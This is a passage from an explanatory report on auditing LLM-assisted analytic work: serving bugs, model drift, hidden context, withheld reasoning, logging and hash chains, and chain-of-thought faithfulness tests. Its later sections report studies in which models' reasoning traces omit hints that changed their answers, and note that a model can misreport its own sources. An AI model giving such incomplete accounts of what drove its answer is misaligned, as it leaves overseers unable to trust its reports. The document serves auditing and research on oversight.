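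Moonshot AI's test of tool calls sends a fixed set of requests to a host and records whether the model calls a tool or simply answers. EvalScope, a testing toolkit that includes a version of the test, describes the main measure as an F1 score against Moonshot AI's own service. The score combines the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report that some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity. Moonshot AI sells the service used as the standard. A sampled model also wouldn't match itself perfectly, so a score somewhat below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

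vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is more informative, because its author traced the differences to their causes. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot AI's service made 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones. The same family of model running on vLLM made only 218 valid calls. The author found three problems:

1. vLLM left out a marker at the end of the prompt that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
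2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and Kimi's template then pasted the programming notation for that list into the prompt.
3. vLLM discarded some sound tool calls because their identification labels had the wrong format. The model had picked up that format from labels earlier in the conversation.

After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools not listed in the request. Moonshot AI's service prevents these with a component that restricts which tokens the model can generate, so even a perfect copy of the weights does not include everything Moonshot's customers use.

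Hosts may also quantise a model, storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. This can make the output worse in ways that short tests miss, so Moonshot AI includes a mathematics test with very long outputs in its checks. This matters for analytic work, where the reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens.

### Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025

Customers who go directly to the model's developer face a similar problem. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September of that year.

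The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a user could get degraded answers for a whole conversation. The rate also depended on how users reached the model, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

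From 25 August, the second bug corrupted the choice of tokens on TPU servers. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. An analyst would probably notice either problem.

The third bug was harder to spot. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A fault in Google's compiler sometimes made that method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two others, but could not reproduce it on one of them, Sonnet 4.

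Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations. A later reviewer could learn from Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that an analysis from 31 August fell within the affected period, but not whether that analysis went to a faulty server.

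### Reasoning effort and hidden instructions

Many products also set how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made in spring 2026 to Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. A notice in the product explained the change, and users could reverse it, but most kept the new default. After users complained, Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

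Suppose the shipping analyst worked in Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 3 March 2026 and left the effort at its default, which was then high. A colleague who repeated the work on 20 March would have got medium effort by default. The reviewer on 10 June might get high effort again, compare that with the analyst's setting, and conclude that the default had not changed in between.

Changes to a system prompt can be just as hard to track. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. A 100-word limit could easily lead a model to omit the caveats from an intelligence or credit judgement.

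Anthropic says none of the three changes affected the API. A developer who used the API directly would have set the effort and written the system prompt in their own code, where a reviewer could read them. Storing instructions with the provider is less reliable. OpenAI let developers save reusable prompts on its service, but it is withdrawing the feature on 30 November 2026 and advises them to move the text into their own software.

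### Why the transcript can differ from what the model read

A model's input may have left out parts of the transcript that appear above its answer, or included material that doesn't appear there, although reviewers naturally assume that the two match.

Some chat products have a memory feature that saves notes about a user from earlier conversations and inserts them into the context window of later ones. If the analyst once told the model that the shipping firm's owners were "obviously a front", that remark could influence the answer on 3 March without appearing in that day's transcript. Memory also complicates reruns. If the analyst repeats the question on 10 June from the same account, the notes may include the March conclusion, so the rerun would not be independent of the first run. If a reviewer uses their own account, the original notes are missing. Vasilyev avoided both problems by running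 every test in a new temporary chat, and analysts could do the same for work that someone may audit.

When a long session approaches the limit of the context window, the software compacts it by replacing the older material in the model's context with a model-written summary. The user may still be able to scroll up and read the full original text. If the 12 shipping documents averaged 20 pages of 500 words, they would total 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. That fits in the largest windows but would take up most of a 200,000-token one.

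Suppose one document says the sanctioned person held 40% of the shares until 2021, and the summary shortens this to "has held a large stake". Without the date, the model may treat the holding as current. A reviewer with the full transcript would see the date and wonder why the model ignored it.

Rahman's *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* tests something similar, though not compaction itself. A model received 60 cases derived from consumer complaints, with the evidence either clean or partly compressed, missing or contradictory. It then made a decision, audited it and handled any escalation. With degraded evidence, the success rate fell at every stage, while the share of correctly formatted outputs tended to rise. Every correctly formatted audit of degraded evidence flagged the problem, but no later step recovered from it. The exact rates mean little because the model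 judged its own success and the experiment ran once on one model. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a correctly formatted answer as a sign that the evidence was intact.

Software can also drop the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps it in the conversation, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit or tool call. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it on every later turn too. If the user sent a message while the model was using tools, the software also cleared the reasoning from the current task. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Human and automated code review and several kinds of testing had missed the bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April.

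The shipping analyst might ask after lunch, "Why did you discount the 2021 filing?" If the software had cleared the morning's reasoning, the model would have to work out a plausible explanation from the documents and its earlier answer. The reply might read like a recollection, and the transcript might not show that the model came up with the explanation afterward.

Moonshot AI's service makes a smaller edit, according to vLLM's post: it relabels all earlier tool calls before the model reads them. This is harmless and even helpful, but the customer's copy of the conversation then doesn't exactly match the model's input. The post recommends checking the final sequence of tokens in difficult cases, since only that sequence establishes what the model received.

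### Sources, tools and the date

Live sources change independently of the model. Between 3 March and 10 June, the shipping firm could file a new list of shareholders, a newspaper could remove an article, and a search engine could reorder its results. The analyst can't prevent these changes but can save what each tool returned.

Tools also change. A register might start matching alternative spellings of a name, so a search that found nothing in March finds an owner in June. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that a new model version, an edited prompt template or an updated document collection can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to the product's own code. An organisation that tracks only its own software updates would miss these changes.

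The date can affect an answer even if every source stays the same. Some systems insert the date into the prompt automatically, as Cooper and colleagues found with Llama 3.2. A model that is told it is June may treat a February shareholder list as out of date. The meaning of a question can also change with the date, since "now" in "Who controls the firm now?" refers to a different time in June than in March.

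### How much answers drift

In the best-known early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when they repeated a question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives these rates as 2.8% and 7.0%. Researchers need a baseline like this to tell drift from random variation.

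Later studies measured more often and found that a model's behaviour can change suddenly. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting an electronic property of materials. One model's typical error shifted by nearly half an electronvolt in one day, after OpenAI changed the service on 20 November 2024. Vasilyev cites a study by Cen and colleagues, who queried 12 models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They saw gradual drift and abrupt changes, and could match only some of the abrupt changes to known updates.

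Vasilyev's own experiment is the closest to an analyst's situation, because it used ordinary chat products and asked for judgements. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot configurations rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because the order of the list changed daily. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for every configuration except Mistral's, so time made little difference when the service stayed the same.

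The service did not always stay the same. Vasilyev identified three changes:

- *Mistral.* On 27 September, the company moved the account to a new version of its product. The visible signs were a renamed privacy mode and, a day later, a missing "Think" option. Average confidence in the ratings of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and the ratings became milder.
- *Claude Sonnet 5.* On six days in September, the chatbot gave August 2026 as the end of its training knowledge instead of January 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated a separate list of proposed reforms as less contested. On the one day in the middle of this period when it gave January again, both measures returned to normal.
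- *Claude Opus 5.* On five days between 15 and 21 September, the share of "no effect" ratings rose from 2.5% to 14.3% at the highest effort setting, and confidence dropped. The chatbot's account of itself didn't change. The episode ended on the day that Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause.

The evidence for the Opus episode is weaker than the rest, because Vasilyev chose those five days only after seeing the data. Even so, 11 of 12 measures differed significantly between all the days before the release and all the days after it.

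These changes mostly altered the strength of a judgement and rarely reversed it. A change in strength still matters when an analyst concludes that something is "probably" true, because a fall of more than one point in confidence on a five-point scale could plausibly turn "probably" into "possibly".

### The shipping firm on 10 June

How much the reviewer can restore depends on what the analyst used on 3 March. In the best case with a commercial service, the analyst used a dated snapshot through an API, with software that stored its own system prompt, settings and tool results, and the reviewer can restore most of the state. Under OpenAI's stated policy, a generally available model with no retirement notice by 3 March would normally still be running 99 days later, on 10 June. A deep-research variant might not be, since three months' notice given on 4 March would expire on 4 June. A preview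 model could have been retired by the end of March.

Even in this case, the reviewer could not find out which hardware handled the request, whether the provider had changed its serving software or number format, or whether a bug like those of August 2025 had affected the session. A public notice might report a problem, but it wouldn't identify the affected requests.

If the analyst used a chat product and saved only the conversation, far more is missing. The reviewer could look up release notes, any published system prompt and the dated filings in the company register. They probably couldn't recover the memory notes that the product inserted on 3 March, the summary that replaced older documents, the reasoning that the software had discarded, or the search results as they stood that day. They also couldn't tell whether the provider had routed the question to a different model or effort level.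 Even if the analyst kept the 12 documents, the reviewer couldn't be certain that all 12 were still in the model's context window when it wrote "probably".

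## What can be recorded, and what providers withhold

An analyst who worked through an API could have saved most of what the reviewer is missing on 10 June. The documents, the register's replies, the system prompt and the settings all pass through software that can write them to a file. The reasoning can't be saved this way because Anthropic and OpenAI generate it on their own servers and don't provide the text.

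### Why agent work needs two records

Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to keep both the interaction log (the conversation) and the runtime trace (the tool calls). The log is enough for a single question to a model without tools. When the model searches registers and opens files by itself, either record alone can be misleading.

Suppose that halfway through the session on 3 March the analyst typed, "Ignore the 2021 filing, it's out of date." Only the interaction log records that instruction. A reviewer who had just the nine tool calls would see that the model opened the filing and never used it, and would probably blame the model. Suppose also that the fifth call searched the register for a misspelled surname and found nothing. Only the runtime trace records that search, so a reviewer who had just the conversation would see the word "probably" but not the failed search.

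Baltes and colleagues want the trace to record each tool call's name, arguments, result and position among the messages. The position matters because a search that ran after the model had drafted its answer can't have informed the draft. They also want the trace to show which instruction files the model loaded. Many agents come with a set of these files and load one only when it seems relevant. If the analyst's office defines "control" in an available file that the model never loaded, the definition had no effect on the answer.

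The record should also include the list of tools available to the model, word for word, because the tools' descriptions and order influence which one it calls.

Some commercial agents show the user a final response but hide the tool calls used to produce it. Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to report what they couldn't observe as a limitation. That is fair for a published study, but it is little help to a reviewer who has to decide whether a sanctions judgement stands. A product that exposes its tool calls is a better choice for work that someone may audit.

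### What Anthropic and OpenAI return

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Differences in thinking across model versions*. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never sees it. Anthropic says that the summary preserves the key ideas, but customers can't check this without seeing the original reasoning.

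Claude models up to Opus 4.6 return a summary by default whenever they reason. From Opus 4.7 onward, the summary field is empty unless the customer requests a summary. An organisation that switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 without changing its code would have stopped recording summaries and would have received no error message.

Some recent Claude models also write short progress notes to the user between tool calls. If the customer has turned summaries on, these notes look the same in the record as summarised reasoning, so a reviewer could mistake a note for a step in the analysis.

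OpenAI doesn't return the reasoning text of its hosted models either. Developers can request a summary, according to documentation from Vercel, a hosting company that passes requests on to many models. But they may not get one. In July 2025, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that more than 90% of responses lacked the requested summary. One user's report about a 2025 model is weak evidence about current models, but it is a good reason to check that the summaries are arriving.

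Both companies charge for the hidden text, and OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens in each response. A reviewer might therefore know that the model wrote 6,000 tokens of reasoning but be able to read only a 200-word summary of it.

| How the analyst used the model | Readable reasoning | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, newer models, default settings | None | Yes |
| Anthropic, summaries turned on | Summary by another model | Yes |
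| OpenAI, responses not stored | Summary at most | Yes |
| OpenAI, responses stored | Summary at most | OpenAI keeps the reasoning; the customer refers to it by an identifier |
| Open-weight model on the analyst's own servers | Full text | Not needed |

### What a reviewer can do with encrypted reasoning

Both companies supply the encrypted copy so that customers can send it back and the model can continue from where it stopped. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends giving the model its earlier reasoning to improve performance and lower cost. Customers can't decrypt the copy. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the log that Claude Code had saved to disk and finding a 600-character signature where he expected to read the reasoning.

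On 10 June, the reviewer could still use the copy by sending the whole March conversation back unchanged and asking why the model gave so little weight to the 2021 filing. The provider would decrypt the March reasoning and put it in the context window, so the model could draw on it, but the reply would still be newly generated text. Several Claude models might refuse if the reviewer instead asked them to write out their reasoning, and Anthropic has a refusal category for this, "reasoning_extraction".

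Reasoning can be reused only with certain models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models can reuse one another's reasoning, but not reasoning from GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 can read reasoning blocks from Opus 5, but only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read blocks that either of them produced. Both companies leave incompatible reasoning out of the context, and Anthropic does so without an error message. A reviewer who had to use a different model might therefore believe that the March reasoning was in the context when it wasn't.

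Anthropic adds two restrictions on reasoning from some recent models. Reasoning blocks from four of them, including Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so an outside auditor would need access to the analyst's account. For seven models, Anthropic also checks that nothing before the reasoning has changed. If an auditor removes one of the 12 documents to see whether the answer changes, but sends the original reasoning with the edited conversation, Anthropic may reject the request.

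Customers who let OpenAI store their responses also depend on how long OpenAI keeps them. In another forum post, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer reported that OpenAI refused to release the encrypted reasoning for stored responses, which made it harder to resume conversations after 30 days. If stored responses last only that long, the March reasoning would have disappeared at the start of April. Organisations with a zero-retention arrangement receive the encrypted copy with each response and have to keep it themselves.

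### The case for withholding, and the objection

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for returning summaries of Claude's reasoning, but doesn't explain what misuse it means. One obvious possibility is a competitor training its own model on that reasoning.

OpenAI gives fuller reasons in its advice on gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show the raw text to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal instructions that the developer gave the model and didn't intend users to see. It also says that developers get the raw text for analysis and safety research. An auditor's purpose is much closer to the developer's than to an end user's, so these reasons don't justify keeping the text from an auditor bound to confidentiality.

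McCanna's title overstates his case, since Anthropic openly calls the text a summary. His stronger complaint is that the company that sells the model also holds the only key to the evidence of how it worked. McCanna read Anthropic's documentation to mean that an enterprise agreement could give access to the full text, but Anthropic now says that no display setting returns it.

The operator of an open-weight model can save all of its reasoning, along with the exact contents of the context window, because the reasoning consists of ordinary tokens produced by the operator's own software. An organisation that must have the full text therefore has to run such a model, which may mean giving up a stronger commercial one. Even a complete trace may not accurately reflect what produced the answer.

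### Manifests, identifiers and failed attempts

A pile of saved messages is hard to use without a description of the run that produced them. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* writes a run manifest, a short file that lists what went into the run. It contains:

- the tool's own version, the exact state of its code and the version of Python;
- the model, temperature and seed;
- hashes of the system description and of the rules that the model had to follow;
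- the full command that started the run.

If someone edits the rules between two runs, the hashes in the two manifests differ. The paper's example command names the model as "anthropic/claude-sonnet-4", without a date, so a manifest should also record the model name returned with each response.

Each line in the tool's log of model calls holds the hashes, the step, the settings, the delay and any error. Because the tool's operator writes the log, a matching hash proves only that a text is the one the operator logged. The paper slightly overstates this by describing the hashes as proof of what the tool sent and received.

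Each request also needs an identifier that connects it to its response. When software makes several calls at once, the results can arrive in a different order, and without identifiers a reviewer could match a search for one company with the results for another. Providers supply some identifiers. For example, the API specification quoted in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* gives every block of reasoning its own identifier. Recording software should also add its own identifiers, because a provider can change the ones it handles, as Moonshot AI's service does with tool calls.

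Failed attempts need their own entries. In the consumer-complaint experiment in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, the ledger lists all 720 planned calls, but the results cover only 713 because seven calls failed with address errors or timeouts. Three of the failures were on clean evidence and four on conflicting evidence. Because the ledger lists them, a reader can see that the missing results were not left out for being inconvenient.

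A more worrying gap arises when an analyst keeps asking until the answer suits them. If the analyst put the shipping question to the model four times, got "possibly" three times and filed the single "probably", the record of that one run would look faultless. Finance has a similar problem with backtests, which simulate a trading strategy on past prices. A researcher who tries enough strategies will find one that does well by chance. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in QuantHarness, a system in which language models develop trading strategies. When the system tries to improve a strategy, it keeps a ledger that software can add to but not edit. Each test counts against a fixed allowance as soon as it starts, even if it fails.

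### A hash chain over three entries

Hashing each entry separately reveals a changed entry but not a missing one. A hash chain can reveal both, because each value depends on the value before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the hash of entry $i$, and $H$ is the function that combines it with the previous chain value. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, whose output is a number of up to 78 digits. To keep the arithmetic simple, $H$ in this example multiplies the previous value by 3, adds the entry's hash and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 0, and the entry hashes are made up.

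| Entry | Its hash | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register search and result | 42 | 3 × 0 + 42 = 42 | 42 |
| 2. "Held 40% until 2021" | 17 | 3 × 42 + 17 = 143 | 43 |
| 3. Answer: "probably" | 63 | 3 × 43 + 63 = 192 | 92 |

Suppose the analyst later deletes "until 2021" from entry 2, which changes its hash from 17 to 58. The second chain value becomes 84 (3 × 42 + 58 = 184) and the third becomes 15 (3 × 84 + 63 = 315). If the analyst instead removes entry 2, the chain ends in 89 (3 × 42 + 63 = 189). Anyone who received the value 92 on 3 March will notice either change.

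The chain gives no protection if the analyst holds the only copy of that last value, because they can edit an entry and recompute everything after it. Somebody else, such as a records office, has to hold a copy. That copy also makes it possible to detect entries deleted from the end of the log. If the analyst deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but it ends in 43, which doesn't match the value held by the records office.

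A file's hash changes with any edit, including a harmless one. Mao and colleagues tested this by adding a comment that didn't affect trading to a strategy's code after a reviewing model had approved it. A check that compared hashes blocked all 14 altered strategies and let 16 unaltered ones through. Without the check, the system accepted all 14 under the old approval. That strictness is useful, but an organisation must keep the exact files, because reformatting a document changes its hash even if every word stays the same.

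A hash can't show that an entry is true, or that the software logged everything it should have. If the fifth search misspelled the owner's surname, the chain preserves the misspelling. A hash also can't show which model wrote the answer; that takes other methods.

### OpenTelemetry's common format

Agent products record their sessions in different formats. Baltes and colleagues cite a study by Bouzenia and Pradel, who converted 120 runs of three programming agents, with 2,822 model interactions, into a single format of thoughts, actions and results. To avoid such conversions, Baltes and colleagues recommend open formats with documented fields, such as OpenInference and the generative-AI conventions of OpenTelemetry.

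OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. It records each operation as a "span", with a start time, an end time, an identifier and the identifier of the operation that triggered it. A reviewer can use these to rebuild a session as a tree, with the shipping question at the top and the model calls and register searches beneath it. The generative-AI conventions add standard names for details such as token counts, the model that the customer requested and the model that responded. Recording both models is useful when a provider can redirect an alias to a different model.

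The conventions make it optional to record the text of prompts and responses, because that text may be sensitive, so a log can comply fully with the conventions and still lack the text a reviewer needs to read.

### Organised and unorganised records

Mao and colleagues also tested how much the arrangement of a record matters. They had GPT-5.5 audit 44 records of strategy development, covering 30 tasks, in three forms. In the organised form, the files had descriptive names, links to related files and an index by type of evidence. The unorganised form contained the same files under numbered labels. The third form contained only the final strategy and its summaries. For each record, the auditor had to find 12 or 13 items, such as the validation report and the approved code, and return the exact location and hash of each.

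| Form of the record | Evidence located | Records replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Organised | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| Same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The result probably exaggerates the benefit of organisation alone. The auditor could use its search tools at most 12 times per record, and it could fetch several items at once only in the organised form. With the unorganised files, it could easily run out of searches before finding everything, and a single missing input file was enough to prevent a replay. The zero therefore doesn't mean that the evidence was gone, and a patient human might have found it.

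The replays also covered only part of the analysis. Software reran the checks and the backtest, then confirmed that the outcome and the approval status matched the record. It reused the reviewing model's saved verdict instead of having the model judge the strategy again. The financial results did not have to match the record.

Even with these limits, the test reflects an important constraint on real audits, which is the auditors' limited time. Software can easily build an index while a session is running. Reconstructing one three months later from numbered files is slow, and the person doing it may guess wrong about which draft came first.

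### Confidentiality

A complete record is at least as sensitive as the most sensitive document in it. The shipping record would reveal whom the government is investigating, what it knows and where the analyst had doubts. If one of the 12 documents is classified, a log containing quotes from it needs the same protection, and the reviewer needs clearance to read the log.

Baltes and colleagues point out that researchers can share their exchanges with a model, whereas confidentiality often prevents them from sharing conversations with human participants. This is true for a researcher who wrote the prompts, but an auditor who pasted in a client's accounts is still bound by confidentiality. For sensitive material, they require researchers to remove personal identifiers, replace proprietary code with placeholders and mark the changes. Such redaction can destroy the most important evidence. If the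 analyst replaced every surname with "Person A", nobody could see that the fifth search had misspelled one.

Storing only hashes, as the hazard-analysis tool does by default, protects long prompts well but short answers badly. Someone who suspects that the answer was "probably", "possibly" or "unlikely" can hash all three words and see which one matches. The usual defence is to add a long, secret random value to each text before hashing it.

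A sensible compromise is to store the texts and random values under restricted access and build the chain from the hashes alone. The organisation can then show outsiders the chain without revealing the contents. If privacy law requires it to erase someone's data, it can delete the text and the random value and leave the chain intact. A reviewer will see that an entry existed and that somebody removed its contents. The organisation still has to reconcile such deletions with any legal duty to keep records.

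Zero-retention arrangements protect confidentiality by leaving no copy with the provider, so the provider cannot replace the file if the analyst loses it.

### What the shipping-firm analyst should have kept

By the end of 3 March, the analyst should have had a restricted folder with the following contents:

- *A manifest.* It names the model version requested and the one reported back, the provider, the reasoning effort, the system prompt, the tools with their descriptions, the date, and whether the product's memory was on.
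- *The interaction log.* It includes every correction the analyst typed and every earlier attempt at the same question.
- *The runtime trace.* It lists the nine tool calls in order, with the exact spelling of each search and the full results, and it has separate entries for attempts that failed.
- *The 12 documents.* They are in the form in which the model received them, together with any summary that later replaced them in the context window.
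- *What the provider released of the reasoning.* This means the summary, the encrypted blocks and the token count, with a note that the raw text was unavailable.
- *An index.* It leads from "probably" to each supporting claim, and from there to the passage or search result behind it. The analyst should check it personally, since a model can misreport its own sources.
- *A hash chain over all of this.* A records office received the last value the same day.

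If the 12 documents come to about 160,000 tokens, their text takes up less than a megabyte, so storage space would not have been an obstacle. With this folder, the reviewer could check the fifth search against the passport spelling of the owner's name within minutes. The reviewer still could not read the 6,000 tokens of reasoning unless the analyst had used an open-weight model and saved its output.

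## What a reviewer can conclude from a recorded chain

Suppose the analyst ran an open-weight model on 3 March, so the folder also holds all 6,000 tokens of reasoning. (With a commercial model, the reviewer would have at most a summary and could run few of the tests that researchers use on traces.) The reviewer must separately establish faithfulness, the degree to which the trace reflects what determined the model's answer, and evidence support, which means that the material available to the model in that session supports the claims in its output.

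Whether a trace is faithful and whether the evidence supports its claims are separate questions. Suppose a trace contains the step "He holds 40% of the shares, so he can probably steer the board", and the answer would have been different without it. The trace is faithful on this point because the step affected the answer. But according to the filing, he held 40% until 2021, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that he holds it now.

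Suppose filings support every claim in the answer, but the model chose the word "probably" because a stored note recorded the analyst's remark that the owners were "obviously a front". The trace never mentions the note, so it leaves out something that determined the answer.

Whether the evidence supports the conclusion matters more than faithfulness for deciding if "probably" can stand, and the reviewer can check it without knowing how the model works. Faithfulness, meaning whether the recorded chain reflects the model's actual reasoning, matters when the reviewer wants to know why the model weighed the evidence as it did, or whether a more neutral question would have produced a different answer.

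### Planting a hint

Researchers can't observe directly what determines a model's answer, so they add an influence of their own and look for it in the trace. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to C, since the hint probably made the difference there.
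4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts they attributed an answer to an expert, and in others they arranged the worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted systematically, and their explanations never mentioned the cause.

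Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it reports what influenced the answer.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 exam questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints swayed 10,276 answers, about 29% of the hinted runs. The rate at which the traces for those answers acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than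 size did.

Hints in which the user suggests an answer had one of the lowest rates, 53.9%, and an analyst is more likely to give this kind of hint by accident than any other. Young had expected hints placed in metadata to have some of the lowest rates instead.

The percentages depend on the counting method. When Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints from the user, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The choice of method can't explain a 50-point gap between the best and worst models, but it may fully explain a ten-point gap between two models. One run per condition also can't separate the effect of a hint from random variation, which changes some answers even at temperature zero. If an answer changed to C by chance,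 the hint had no influence that the trace should have reported.

A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint in what they show users. But final answers are much shorter, which may be enough to explain the difference. A trace can also contain the keyword while dismissing the hint. A reviewer who has only the final answer will usually see no sign of a hint's influence.

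### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish an unfaithful trace from an incomplete one. A trace is only a few sentences long, so it has to leave out most of the enormous calculation it describes.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then ran two other tests on the failed traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would mean the trace had contributed to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed traces passed, and in one setting 60% did. In the other test, they made the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For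 the smallest model, at least half of the traces that could undergo this test passed it.

Zaman and Srivastava also drew 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint. With the professor's opinion, one model reached almost 90% at $k=16$. They take this as evidence that much of the silence comes from compression. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because a low rate of mentions adds up over 16 attempts. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention would be

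$$1-(1-0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

An auditor has only the one trace the analyst recorded, rather than the best of 16. Extra attempts made almost no difference for hints in metadata or hints marked with black squares, so compression is a poor explanation in those cases.

They also found, more usefully for a reviewer, that a hint can act through the trace without appearing in it. The note about a "front" could lead the model to look harder for family ties among the shareholders, write down the ones it found, and reach "probably" from them. Each written step would have contributed to the answer, but the trace would still omit the reason for the slant. If the trace mentions the note, the reviewer has something to investigate. Its absence from the trace is no evidence that it had no effect, so the reviewer has to look for the note itself in the session record.

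### Cutting and altering the trace

Another family of tests changes the reasoning but not the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces per question, most of them three to six sentences long. They then cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all five, the last four sentences did not change its answer.

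The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning trace. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The change led it to a wrong answer even though 7.2% was still an option.

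The results varied greatly between tasks. The last two columns of the table below show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over every point where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer differs after a cut | Answer differs after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
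| LogiQA (civil-service logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the trace improved accuracy through something other than its stated reasoning. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the improvement. Rewording it made little difference, so the model wasn't encoding information in its choice of words. Both results come from a 2023 model that wrote about four sentences per question.

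A reviewer could cut the shipping trace after its opening paragraph and ask the model for an answer 100 times. If the answer is already "probably" in 95 of them, the written discussion of the filings barely affected the verdict. The discussion could still be accurate, because the model had the documents in its context window and may have weighed them in the same way before writing anything. Lanham and colleagues note that each of their tests can rule out one way for a trace to be unfaithful, but none can prove that it is faithful.

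### Resampling from one sentence

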